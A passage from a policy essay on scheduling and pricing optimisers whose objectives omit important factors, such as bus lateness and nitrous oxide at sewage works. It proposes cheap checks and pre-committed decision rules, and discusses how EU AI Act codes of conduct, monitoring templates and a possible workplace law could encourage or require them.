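| Airline seats | What low-fare customers would have paid | Sales on a few flights with the low fare closed |
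| School buses | Lateness and journey times | Arrival times at each school |
| Data-centre cooling | Power that servers waste in warm air | Total energy for a fixed amount of computing |
| Air supply at a sewage works | Nitrous oxide | Gas readings above the tanks |
| Delivery time limits | Whether a trip is legal | Share of trips faster than the law allows |

Most of these measurements are cheap. Louisville's buses already had GPS. The airline could run its test by closing the low fare on one flight in 50, which would cost at most 2% of revenue even if nobody on that flight would pay more. If everyone would pay the high fare, as in the earlier example, the test flight would bring in twice the usual revenue and expose the error at once. Nitrous oxide is harder to measure well because emissions vary over time and across the tanks.

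A list of omissions leaves out any that people haven't thought of. Dantzig would not have listed salt before he saw the bouillon cubes. Measuring a few things outside the objective helps with known omissions. To find the others, owners also need to look at complaints and at the plans that staff consistently override, as they did at the supermarket chain.

Notes can also become a formality. Louisville's leaders knew about the expected delays, so another document would have changed nothing unless it required them to act. They could have decided in advance to keep the old timetable if more than, say, 10% of buses in a trial arrived after the bell. Whoever makes that decision should not be the person who promised the savings.

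The EU could encourage such notes without creating a new risk class. The AI Act already provides for codes of conduct under which companies voluntarily apply high-risk requirements to other systems. The Commission must also publish a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, and practical examples of how to meet the AI literacy duty. It could add a question to the template about what the objective omits, and a lesson to the examples on reading a scheduler's objective, both at almost no cost.

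Voluntary measures will appeal most to owners who lose money from their own mistakes, and those owners need the least persuading. Compulsory measures would make more sense where an employer or a public body imposes the plan on people who cannot easily refuse it. industriAll Europe wants a separate law on AI at work, which could include such a duty for shift planning. But if that law used the AI Act's definition of AI, an employer could argue that an ordinary solver falls outside it. A duty that applies to the roster, however the employer produced it, would avoid that argument. Oregon's rules on notice and rest already apply to schedules in this way.
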